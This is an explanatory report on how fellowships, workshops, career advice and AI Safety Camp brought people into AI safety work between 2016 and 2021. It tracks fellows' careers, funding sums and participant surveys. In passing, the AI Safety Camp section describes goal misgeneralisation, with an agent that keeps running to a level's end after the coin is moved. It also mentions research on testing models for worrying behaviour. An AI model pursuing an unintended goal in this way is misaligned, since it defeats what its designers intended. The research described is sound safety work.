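# Fellowships, workshops and career advice as routes into AI safety work, 2016–2021

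## The four programmes and what counts as entering the field

AI safety aims to reduce the harm advanced AI systems could do, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Technical researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and policy researchers study how governments and companies should handle the technology. Between 2016 and 2021, philanthropists funded several programmes to bring people into this work. Four of them left a public record: career advising by 80,000 Hours, the Open Phil AI Fellowship for PhD students, AI Safety Camp (AISC) and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS). It is fairly easy to find people who went through one of these programmes and later worked in AI safety, but much harder to tell whether the programme contributed to that.

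### A small field that wanted people

In 2014 AI safety work took place almost entirely at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year, and that spending in 2016 was about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations. The research groups were still tiny. MIRI had the largest technical one, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. A newcomer who wanted a technical job outside the universities could therefore apply to four main employers with about a dozen safety researchers between them. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that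 fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In this period, the nonprofit did mathematical research on how to give an AI system goals that match human ones. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default, so publications are a poor guide to what the people it hired afterwards did.

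The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a separate nonprofit whose workshops mainly teach reasoning techniques, but AI Impacts counted at least part of CFAR's budget as AI safety spending. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015.

Most organisations then working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Not all of its members cared about AI. In a survey of 1,450 of them around 2017, 41% gave poverty reduction as their top priority, while the movement's leaders tended to favour work on the long-term future. EA therefore included many people who wanted a useful career but had not settled on AI safety, and many participants in the four programmes came from EA.

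Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in the period. Its money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI safety by October 2016. That is more than AI Impacts estimated the whole field spent that year.

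In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy was limited by staff time and a shortage of grants it could make quickly, rather than by money. He found that few people at the AI risk organisations had substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. One of his remedies was "pipeline building", which meant funding fellowships and similar programmes to produce more people who knew both subjects. He thought a larger field might be worth having even if its research in those years proved useless.

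Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, developed the case a year later. A research field needs professors to host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) expected money to help most directly on the technical side, because machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. He admitted that Open Philanthropy did not know where to find such people for policy and strategy. He also wanted to track the field's growth to learn which kinds of grant helped. The four programmes' records are now about the closest available substitute for that tracking.

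Organisations across EA also reported that they lacked people more than money. In August 2016, sixteen of them, including MIRI, CFAR and Open Philanthropy, rated themselves on a scale from 1 (short mainly of talent) to 5 (short mainly of funding), and the average was 2.1 (80,000 Hours, *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?*, 2017). In the follow-up, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (80,000 Hours, 2017), respondents scored the two shortages separately from 0 to 4, giving talent 2.5 and funding 1.2. 80,000 Hours (2018) got much the same answers a year later.

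These surveys are weaker evidence than they look. They covered animal charities and global health groups as well as AI safety. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that many respondents answered hard questions quickly. It was also one of the organisations surveyed, even though its own work was supplying talent. In 2016 management teams spent more of their time on fundraising (12%) than on hiring (9%), which is unexpected if they could not find staff. By late 2018 EA members were asking why employers supposedly short of talent turned so many of them away. In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a note saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to name the specific skills a problem needed. The distinction matters for training programmes, which can produce committed newcomers whom no employer wants to hire.

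### How quiet the low-attention years were

The low-attention years are 2016 to 2021. They fall between the burst of publicity in 2014 and 2015, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI, and the surge in attention that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Public attention to AI rose mostly after 2021. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction in 2016, when its series begins, compared with 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that for most of the preceding decade people around the world searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs, and that searches for AI then roughly tripled in under a year.

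The contrast with 2014–2015 is less certain. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 and counted those that mentioned AI together with terms such as "killer robots", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk". Such articles peaked as a share of all AI articles in 2015 and had fallen to 0.2% by 2020. But most of the search terms concern autonomous weapons, and the peak coincided with a campaign against them. The share also fell partly because other AI coverage grew quickly. There were 96 such articles in 2020, well above the nine-year average of 53.

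Other evidence makes "low attention" a doubtful description of 2016–2021 compared with 2014–2015, though it is a fair one compared with 2023. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the story made the front page of the *New York Times*. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) shows that the newspaper's coverage of AI had been climbing since late 2009. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched English-language news for articles that mention both AI and existential risk, and saw a marked rise from about 2017. The publicity of 2014–2015 may not have reached very far either, since AI was practically absent through 2015 from the newspaper articles about the apocalypse counted in a piece published in The Conversation.

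Public attention to AI risk is another route into the field. When newspapers discuss the subject every week, a student can become interested without encountering any programme. This happens less often in quieter periods, so a programme then deserves somewhat more credit for the people who came through it, though many of them had already heard about AI risk from EA.

### The programmes

80,000 Hours, the oldest of the four programmes, began in 2011 as a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It says it has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It publishes articles and a podcast and advises some readers individually. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff replaced group workshops in early 2017 with calls of 30 to 60 minutes, with introductions and follow-up afterwards. It advised people on several causes, so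 only some of its participants are relevant to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship itself and named the first fellows in May 2018. The fellowship supported PhD students in machine learning for up to five years. Fellows could choose their own research, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year to help them form a community.

Volunteers from the AI safety community started AI Safety Camp (AISC) and held the first camp on Gran Canaria in April 2018. It was for students and people early in their careers who wanted to try research before committing to it. They worked in small teams, first remotely and then in person for about ten days. Later camps moved online and ran for several months.

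MIRI and CFAR ran AIRCS from 2018 until early 2020, when the pandemic stopped it. The four-day workshops were free for participants, including travel. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers looked for technically able people in communities, such as functional programmers, whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem.

Three of the four programmes did not begin until 2018, so the record for 2016 and 2017 mostly covers 80,000 Hours. Someone who joined a 2018 programme as a new graduate student might not have finished training by the end of 2021.

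### Participants, entrants and counterfactual entrants

From here on, AI safety work means paid or funded technical or policy work whose main aim is to reduce harm from advanced AI. A participant is anyone a programme funded, hosted or advised. An entrant is a participant who later did AI safety work, whether or not the programme was the cause. A counterfactual entrant is one who would not have entered the field without the programme.

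Suppose 100 people attend a workshop and 30 of them later work in AI safety, but 22 of those 30 would have done so anyway. The workshop has 100 participants, 30 entrants and 8 counterfactual entrants. Its organisers can truthfully report that 30% of attendees entered the field, but a donor who reads this as the workshop's effect will overestimate it almost fourfold.

An evaluator can establish the 30 from staff pages and publications, but the 22 refers to a world without the workshop, which nobody can observe. To estimate it, the evaluator has to ask the entrants what they would have done, find similar people who did not attend, or guess. The definition also excludes people who would have entered the field later anyway. If the workshop brings someone in in 2019 instead of 2021, the field gains two years of work, but the count of counterfactual entrants stays the same.

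The 22 is likely to be large because of selection bias, since programmes choose people who are already likely to enter the field. Open Philanthropy picked its first fellows from more than 180 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term impacts central to their research (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). 80,000 Hours chose to advise those who "have the best chance of getting into our priority paths". In September 2017 it received 225 applications and advised 41 people. Most of the people it advised already had some involvement in EA. This is a sensible use of an adviser's time, but it means that a high rate of entry may show mainly that the staff were good at picking. AIRCS, with its interest in functional programmers, may have reached further outside the usual circle, though its attendees still had to care enough about AI risk to apply.

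Response bias affects the other number, the 30, when it comes from a survey. People who got what they wanted from a programme are more likely to answer its emails. If 24 of the 30 entrants reply, and 24 of the other 70 participants, the survey puts the rate of entry at 50% instead of 30%, even though it misses six entrants. Extra follow-up can find some of the successes that would otherwise be missed. 80,000 Hours recorded 11 and 13 large changes of career plan in two months of 2017 when its staff made an extra effort to follow up, compared with about 7 in a normal month.

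Whether someone has entered the field also depends on who counts as working in AI safety. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. AI Impacts counted projects that called themselves AI safety or that people in the field regarded as such, and left out computer scientists who study verification or transparency for other reasons. One of the first Open Phil fellows worked on robots that learn under theoretical safety guarantees. He would count under a generous definition, but under a strict one that would depend on why he did the work.

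Career stage causes the same problem. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that about 30% of the people whose large plan changes it counted, across all causes, had not yet passed a milestone such as admission to a graduate programme. They are not entrants under the definition above, though some may have become entrants since. Three programmes could also count the same career if one person took advice from 80,000 Hours, attended AISC and then won a fellowship.

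## Career histories: the PhD students funded by Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy named all 30 students who won its AI fellowship between 2018 and 2021 and published a short description of each student's research. Outsiders can therefore follow these careers without depending on who answers a survey, though a career history rarely shows why someone went where they did.

### What the fellowship offered

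In October 2021, Open Philanthropy advertised fellowships of up to five years, with possible renewal. Each year, a fellow would receive tuition and fees, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs such as equipment and travel. Two years earlier, the stipend and research money had been the same and support had lasted through the fifth year of the PhD, according to Rutgers GradFund, an office that helps graduate students find funding. Under those earlier terms, a student who won the fellowship near the end of the second year would have had about three years of support.

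The 2021 call also welcomed students who already had funding, if the mission and the community of fellows appealed to them. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's main worry was not that good students could not afford to work on AI safety. It evidently thought the community and the fellowship's name were valuable too.

Open Philanthropy judged applicants on their academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and desire to build their research around AI's large-scale, long-term effects. The wording changed slightly between rounds. The call in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) asked for interest in "increasing the probability of positive outcomes from transformative AI". Neither version required applicants to have worked on AI safety or to promise to do so. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable and to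 act on their conclusions.

Open Philanthropy did tell applicants what it had in mind. Its example topics centred on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even once the systems are much more capable than the designers. Many of the examples fell into three areas:

- Reward learning is the attempt to have a system learn what people want, for tasks too complicated for anyone to write the goal down. A system told only to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it.
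- Reliability means behaving as intended on inputs unlike those in training, including inputs that someone has designed to cause a failure.
- Interpretability means being able to inspect a trained model and work out why it does what it does.

Open Philanthropy also encouraged applications on other topics. A student who spent five years on reliability was therefore doing what the funder had asked for, even if the student wanted to improve medical software and the work falls outside a strict definition of AI safety. Much of the disagreement about how many fellows "went into AI safety" is about whether to count students like this.

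### Classes, applicants and sums

The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020 while the number of places stayed small.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Total award | Award per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
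| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| All four | 30 | over 1,130 | about 2.7% | $7,170,000 | $239,000 |

The applicant numbers and the funding totals for the first three classes come from Open Philanthropy. The 2021 total is less certain. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives a total of $1,000,000 for four fellows but includes names and biographies for five, so five must be the right number. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists five fellows and $1,300,000. The $300,000 difference is roughly what one more fellow would cost, so Open Philanthropy most likely added a fifth student and never corrected the summary.

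The figures for the first class also differ, though by less. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,245,000, and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000 for the same seven people. Open Philanthropy called its totals estimates because it could not know future tuition fees or exchange rates, and one figure may be a revision of the other. The two organisations' figures for 2019 and 2020 match. Using the lower figure for both years in which they differ would reduce the total from $7.17 million to $6.76 million, which makes little difference to what follows.

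The award per fellow seems to vary with how much of the degree remained. Five years of stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition, so the 2018 average of $178,000 suggests that several of those fellows were already partway through their degrees. Aditi Raghunathan, for instance, was in her second year at Stanford. The sums cover only the students' support, not the staff time spent reading more than 1,100 applications.

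Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, so the fellows were bound to be unusual. Noam Brown and Chris Maddison had each won a best paper award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Lydia T. Liu and Max Simchowitz had won one at another, ICML. Most of the 30 could expect good research careers even without the fellowship.

### What the fellows were studying when they won

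The biographies on the class pages describe all 30 fellows as they were when selected. The fellows sort fairly well into three groups. The first contains those who described a goal related to human values or preferences, such as building AI that learns what people want. The second contains those who instead named reliability, safe behaviour, interpretability, fairness or effects on society, and the third contains everyone else.

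| Class | Human values or preferences | Reliability, interpretability, social effects | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 5 | 13 | 12 |

Only five fellows were clearly working on alignment, or something close to it, when they applied. The first, Smitha Milli, appears in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. She studied how a system can learn a user's preferences when the user behaves irrationally, or when people change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. Dan Hendrycks (2020) was building tasks to measure how well a model's behaviour matches human values. Leqi Liu (2020) worked on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2021) worked on inferring people's goals with models that account for their limited reasoning. Collin Burns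 (2021) wanted AI systems to be more trustworthy and aligned with human values, and was especially interested in using language to interpret and control them.

The middle group is the largest. Andrew Ilyas wanted machine learning systems to be robust, Julius Adebayo worked on privacy and bias as well as robustness, and Meena Jagadeesan studied the incentives that automated decisions create. All of this work could bear on the safety of advanced AI, but it also interested many researchers who had never thought about AI risk.

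Some of the others were working on making AI more powerful or cheaper. Aidan Gomez was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman, one of the fellows Open Philanthropy chose in 2020, wanted to cut the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. Stanislav Fort, also chosen that year, combined the theory of deep learning with applications in physics, from X-ray astronomy to quantum computing.

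A paragraph of biography is weak evidence, and the rule misclassifies at least one fellow. It places Ethan Perez among the others because he described his aim as building systems that can answer questions people cannot, which sounds like an ordinary ambition for AI. But if no human knows the answer, no human can supply correct training examples or check the output. Alignment researchers regard this as one of their central difficulties, since they expect to have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Perez was probably closer to AI safety in 2020 than most of the fellows in the middle group.

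### Where they went

The class of 2018 has had the longest time to finish a degree and settle into a job. Personal or employer web pages list a recent position for six of its seven fellows.

Noam Brown went furthest from AI safety, at least on the strict definition, because his research at OpenAI is on making AI more capable. As a student at Carnegie Mellon, he created Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. At OpenAI he became a leading researcher on reasoning models, which spend more computation on a question before answering it. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* notes that he shared credit for the first of them, o1. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) attributed AI progress since 2019 mainly to scaling data and computing power, and presented reasoning as a new dimension to scale. Michael Janner, who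 had not yet started his PhD when he won the fellowship, also went to OpenAI. By his own account, he works there on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.

When Jon Gauthier won his fellowship, he wrote that he and Open Philanthropy would be supporting "more interpretable, robust systems for language understanding" and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. He now works in cognitive science and neuroscience as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, where he uses computational models to explain how people understand speech and how their brains respond to it. Chris Maddison became a professor at the University of Toronto. He describes his aim as understanding how the structure of data gives rise to abilities in AI systems, and then building systems for medicine and biology.

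Two others kept working on topics close to those on Open Philanthropy's list. Raghunathan is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and works on machine learning systems with guarantees of robustness, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. Felix Berkenkamp joined the industrial company Bosch. Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Felix Berkenkamp* lists safe exploration as one of his fields, meaning methods that let a system learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits. He was still writing on the subject in 2026, when he and four colleagues published a journal paper on safe optimisation.

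None of these six people works mainly on reducing harm from advanced AI, though two do research on related problems. Ruth Fong, the seventh member of the class, was studying how to explain the internal representations of neural networks when she won funding. If she stayed with that subject, three of the seven work on related problems.

The later classes look different, at least among the fellows whose careers are best known. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in 2022. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Perez went to Anthropic and was lead author of a 2022 paper on using language models to write tests that uncover worrying behaviour in other models. Burns was first author of a 2023 OpenAI paper on whether a weak model can supervise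 a stronger one. Dami Choi, from the class of 2020, works at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Gomez instead co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, in 2019.

| Fellow | Class | Later work | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon; robust machine learning | Adjacent |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch; safe exploration | Adjacent |
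| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Professor, Toronto; AI for medicine and biology | Other |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoctoral researcher, UCSF; language and the brain | Other |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | OpenAI; language models and ChatGPT | Other |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | OpenAI; reasoning models | Other |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere | Other |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Co-founded the Center for AI Safety | Mainly safety |
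| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Anthropic; testing models for harmful behaviour | Mainly safety |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | Transluce; understanding AI systems | Mainly safety |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | OpenAI; supervising stronger models | Mainly safety |

At least four of the 30 fellows therefore went on to work that is mainly about safety. The number could be higher, because the table leaves out 19 people. Four out of eleven would be a misleading estimate of the rate, because the table includes Hendrycks, Perez, Burns and Gomez on account of their later prominence, and prominent fellows are not a representative sample of the group.

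AI safety work includes funded research, so a strict count could also include students who used the fellowship for alignment research. They would count as entrants from their first year, whatever job they took afterwards. Including Milli, Leqi Liu and Tan on that basis would raise the strict total to seven, or 23% of the fellows. Whether they should count depends on their motives, because a method for inferring people's preferences can help align advanced AI but can equally well improve a recommendation system.

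A generous count adds everyone in the middle group of the biographies, which brings the total to 19 of the 30, or 63%. This count assumes that students kept working on roughly what they had described. The same facts can therefore yield a figure of 13% or 63% for the share of fellows who entered AI safety. The lower figures are more useful for estimating how many people the field gained, since a professor of robust machine learning may have no interest in advanced AI. But the strict minimum of four is surely too low for the fellowship as a whole.

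### How much the fellowship changed

Even if the strict count is seven, the fellowship may have brought in far fewer than seven people who would not otherwise have entered the field, because most of the seven were already working on alignment when they applied. In 2020, Hendrycks described his research as identifying the components that safe AI needs. Burns named alignment with human values as a goal before he started his PhD. Funding and the company of other fellows may have helped them do more or better work, but it is hard to believe that either of them would otherwise have chosen another field.

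Choi is the most plausible exception among the four with later safety jobs. In 2020 she wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable, an ordinary research interest with some bearing on safety. David Duvenaud and Maddison, a fellow from 2018, supervised her at Toronto. She and another of Maddison's former PhD students now work at Transluce, a laboratory concerned with AI safety. The fellowship may have had nothing to do with this, but any influence it had through Maddison's students would be missing from the tally of careers, which covers only the fellows' own jobs and counts Maddison as a zero.

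Many fellows could also have completed a PhD with other funding. Raghunathan also held a Google fellowship, Lydia T. Liu had one from Microsoft, Clare Lyle was a Rhodes Scholar, and Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind while he finished his doctorate. For students like these, the stipend did not decide whether they became researchers. It could have affected what they worked on, by making them less dependent on a supervisor's grants, and the gatherings could have introduced them to people who took AI risk seriously, but neither effect can be seen from a staff page.

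A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups would be similar in ability and in their interest in AI's long-term impacts, so a difference in how many later worked on safety would be decent evidence that the fellowship had an effect. Open Philanthropy published only the winners' names, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. With 30 fellows, even a fairly large effect might not show up clearly.

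### Strong researchers or committed ones

Sending fellows into safety jobs was also probably not the main aim. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants and helped to run the 2020 selection, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She was replying to anon a, a pseudonymous writer who wanted funders to support a different kind of student. The fellows' biographies support her description.

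The proposal was for up to three extra scholarships a year for PhD students who had already decided to work on AI safety. Funders were already supporting several small groups of early-career people, including Open Philanthropy's fellows, research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. If those groups were worth funding, anon a argued, safety-minded PhD students in general were too, because they were not much weaker on average. Students in computer science departments ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth, such as those at Toronto or the Australian National University, seemed comparable to several of the groups already funded.

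There were also practical arguments for funding more PhD students. They need less supervision than master's students or independent researchers, produce work that academics take more seriously, and are more likely to stay in the field. An interested student is also one of the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic. Reading about 100 applications a year would take little time compared with the research three additional students could do in five years. If the funder was worried about the quality of applicants, it could require admission to a top-ten university, though this would have excluded many of the students anon a was defending.

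Olsson declined to make the whole case for the fellowship and only pointed out errors. Besides the point about who the fellows were, she objected to inferring the quality of a large pool from that of a small group within it. The pool also includes weaker candidates, so its average can be much lower. Her logic is right, because Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than one applicant in 30, and the quality of its fellows is therefore very weak evidence of the quality of students at large. Anon a replied by dropping the comparison with the fellows, conceding that if Open Philanthropy did not expect them to do safety research then the reason for funding them must be "quite different". The comparison with the other groups, which Olsson's comment did not address, still stood.

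Another contributor objected to both kinds of scholarship on the grounds that good candidates for a machine learning PhD rarely go without funding, and that even a student with outside money usually has to work on something the supervisor cares about. On this view, Open Philanthropy may mostly have been buying prestige for AI safety by attaching its name to students the rest of the field admired. In reply, anon a said that a funder could choose students whose supervisors were already interested in safety, which answers the objection about research topics but not the one about funding.

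Most committed students will enter AI safety, but many of them would have done so without the fellowship. Strong students with no commitment are less likely to enter, but those who do are more likely to have done so because of the fellowship. The class of 2018 is the clearest case of funding the second kind of student, and none of the six people whose careers are described above converted to safety in the strict sense. Six is a small sample, though. If each had had a one in five chance of moving into safety because of the fellowship, there would still have been about a one in four chance that none of them did.

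The results look better in light of Daniel Dewey's reasons for funding the field. Dewey, the grant investigator for the first fellows, had argued that AI safety needed professors who could take on students. Raghunathan is now such a professor, in one of the world's leading computer science departments, and her group later received further support from Open Philanthropy, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. She does not appear in a strict count of entrants, but she may serve Dewey's purpose better than another junior employee at a safety organisation would, provided that some of her students apply the work to advanced AI.

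Open Philanthropy did support committed students at least once, on a small scale. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. It described this as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", which is very close to what anon a wanted. Each scholarship cost about $40,000 a year, less than a fellow's stipend and research allowance alone.

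### The last class

By 2022 the fellowship itself had moved towards committed students. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* introduced eleven fellows, at least seven of whom described research on human values, preferences or intentions, compared with five of the 30 fellows in the four earlier classes. Lauro Langosco gave AI alignment as his primary interest, and Erik Jenner was looking for alignment methods that would scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. Open Philanthropy had chosen the 2022 fellows by April, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out, so the surge of attention after its release cannot explain the change. More students in machine learning departments may have been working on alignment by then, or the selectors may have come to prefer those who were.

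The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, probably contributed to this. It had begun its own PhD fellowship in 2021 and split the cost of five of the eleven fellows with Open Philanthropy. The institute's rules come much closer than Open Philanthropy's to testing whether students would have entered AI safety without the award. According to the institute's *PhD Fellows*, the award is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, and those already in a PhD qualify if they would otherwise lack funding for such work. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from students who did not need the money.

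The eleven fellows of 2022 seem to have been the last, since Open Philanthropy's list of grants for the fellowship showed none after that year when checked in 2025. Open Philanthropy may have stopped because the institute's fellowship made a second one look redundant, or because it had better uses for the staff time, but these are guesses. The institute has since announced a pause in its own programme, with no applications accepted in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the direction. Support for Open Philanthropy's fellows lasted well beyond the final selection, since the awards could run for five years and one member of the last class, Cassidy Laidlaw, put off starting until 2023.

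## Tracking and surveying participants: AI Safety Camp

Volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp for about €580 per participant, a tiny fraction of the cost of an Open Phil AI fellow, and accepted nearly everyone who applied. At that price, the camp only had to change a few careers to be worth running. The main evidence that it did is a 2024 assessment of what participants went on to do, which the camp's organisers commissioned.

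### From application to write-up

Linda Linsefors came up with the camp because she wanted people to do AI safety research with. She took the idea to an EA conference in London in November 2017, and four other volunteers soon joined her. In their account of the first camp, Linsefors and a co-author write that it was for people who already accepted that AI alignment mattered. The organisers thought that winning over researchers from neighbouring fields was a separate project that would not mix well with the camp. The camp was therefore unlikely to bring in anyone who had never considered AI safety, and at most could help people who were interested but had not started.

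Each applicant had an interview. Accepted applicants listed topics they wanted to work on, which could range from the mathematical theory of agents to policy, and formed five teams around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks. Some divided up the reading, and others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers. They then spent ten days in a hostel on Gran Canaria, where they presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. The camp had no teachers, but two people who had mentored at CFAR workshops were there to help with personal problems and disagreements within teams.

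The organisers found it hard to arrange outside advice for the teams. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, so the advice might come too late if the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics. If they wrote earlier, they were likely to ask people who specialised in other topics.

Teams produced papers, blog posts or software, sometimes long after the camp. One team began a paper on reinforcement learning in April 2018 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2021. AI Safety Camp's list of research has 29 entries for the first five camps: 5 papers, 16 blog posts or videos and 8 pieces of software.

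The best known of the papers came from the 2021 camp and concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Lauro Langosco, the paper's first author, won an Open Phil AI Fellowship the following year, so both programmes could count him as a success.

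Adam Shimi's team wrote a series of posts in 2020 about what it means for a system to have goals. The organisers noted that Shimi was already working on the subject and would probably have written about as much without them.

### From a hostel to video calls

The figures below come from the statistics that AI Safety Camp keeps on each edition.

| Camp | Dates | Place | Applied | Accepted | Took part | Cost |
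|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 31 | 27 | 20 | €11,572 |
| 2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Near Prague | 57 | 37 | 27 | €14,762 |
| 3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 40 | 28 | about €21,000 |
| 4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online | 36 | 32 | 24 | $11,162 |
| 5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | 39 | 23 | 22 | $10,191 |
| 6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | 229 | 49 | 45 | $3,013 |

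The first five camps had 121 participants in total, counting people again each time they returned. At Madrid, seven of the organisers also took part, five of whom had attended before. The costs are low partly because volunteers organised the camps. Linsefors gives slightly different figures for the first camp, with 32 applicants and 25 acceptances.

The table leaves out the AI Safety Research Program (AISRP), which some of the organisers ran in the autumn of 2019. They had planned it as the fourth camp but gave it a new name. According to AISRP, 44 people applied, each with a research proposal, and 20 got in. They spent five days near Oxford with ten senior researchers before forming six teams. Adding these 20 participants brings the total through 2021 to about 141.

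The fourth camp was planned for Toronto but moved online because of the pandemic. It still lasted ten days. The fifth ran for four months, with periods of intensive work and a final weekend of presentations. The statistics list 12 teams for the fifth camp, but AI Safety Camp's summary of the teams' research describes six, which is more plausible for 22 people.

Moving online made the camp cheaper but seems to have weakened contact between teams. Participants rated how likely they were to ask someone outside their team for help at 3.28 out of 5 after the 2020 camp, 3.00 in 2021 and 2.74 in 2022. Overall satisfaction also fell, from 4.46 at Madrid to 3.83 at the first online camp, though the organisers had reworded the question. Satisfaction recovered to 4.16 in 2021. If a camp leads to jobs partly through the people participants meet there, the online camps were less useful for finding work.

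### Who paid, and what they doubted

Four donors paid for the first camp. Linsefors's relatives Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave €4,000, the EA donor Greg Colbourn €3,430, MIRI €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism €2,961. From 2019 the main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which takes donations from the public and makes small grants, many to people entering AI safety. By 2021 it had made four grants to the camp, totaling $180,000. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained all four grants and was unusually frank about how little he knew.

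The first grant, of $25,000, was for the camp in Madrid. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka wrote that past participants had given him broadly positive feedback and that people in Europe had few other ways to start working on alignment. He worried that, because there were so few alternatives, the camp might become the centre of alignment research in Europe and could do lasting damage there if it was not very good. He also feared conflict between people living together for ten days. Nicole Ross, who handled grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought that very talented people might come away with a low opinion of AI safety if the other participants were much weaker.

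Habryka had said he would want to talk to the organisers much more before giving them anything else. They applied again within months, and he recommended $41,000 for the event near Oxford without having had that conversation. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report, he called it the grant he was "most uncertain" about in the round. His biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback and mentoring. Every team at the Prague camp had produced something, but he found no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on their work. He then discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers.

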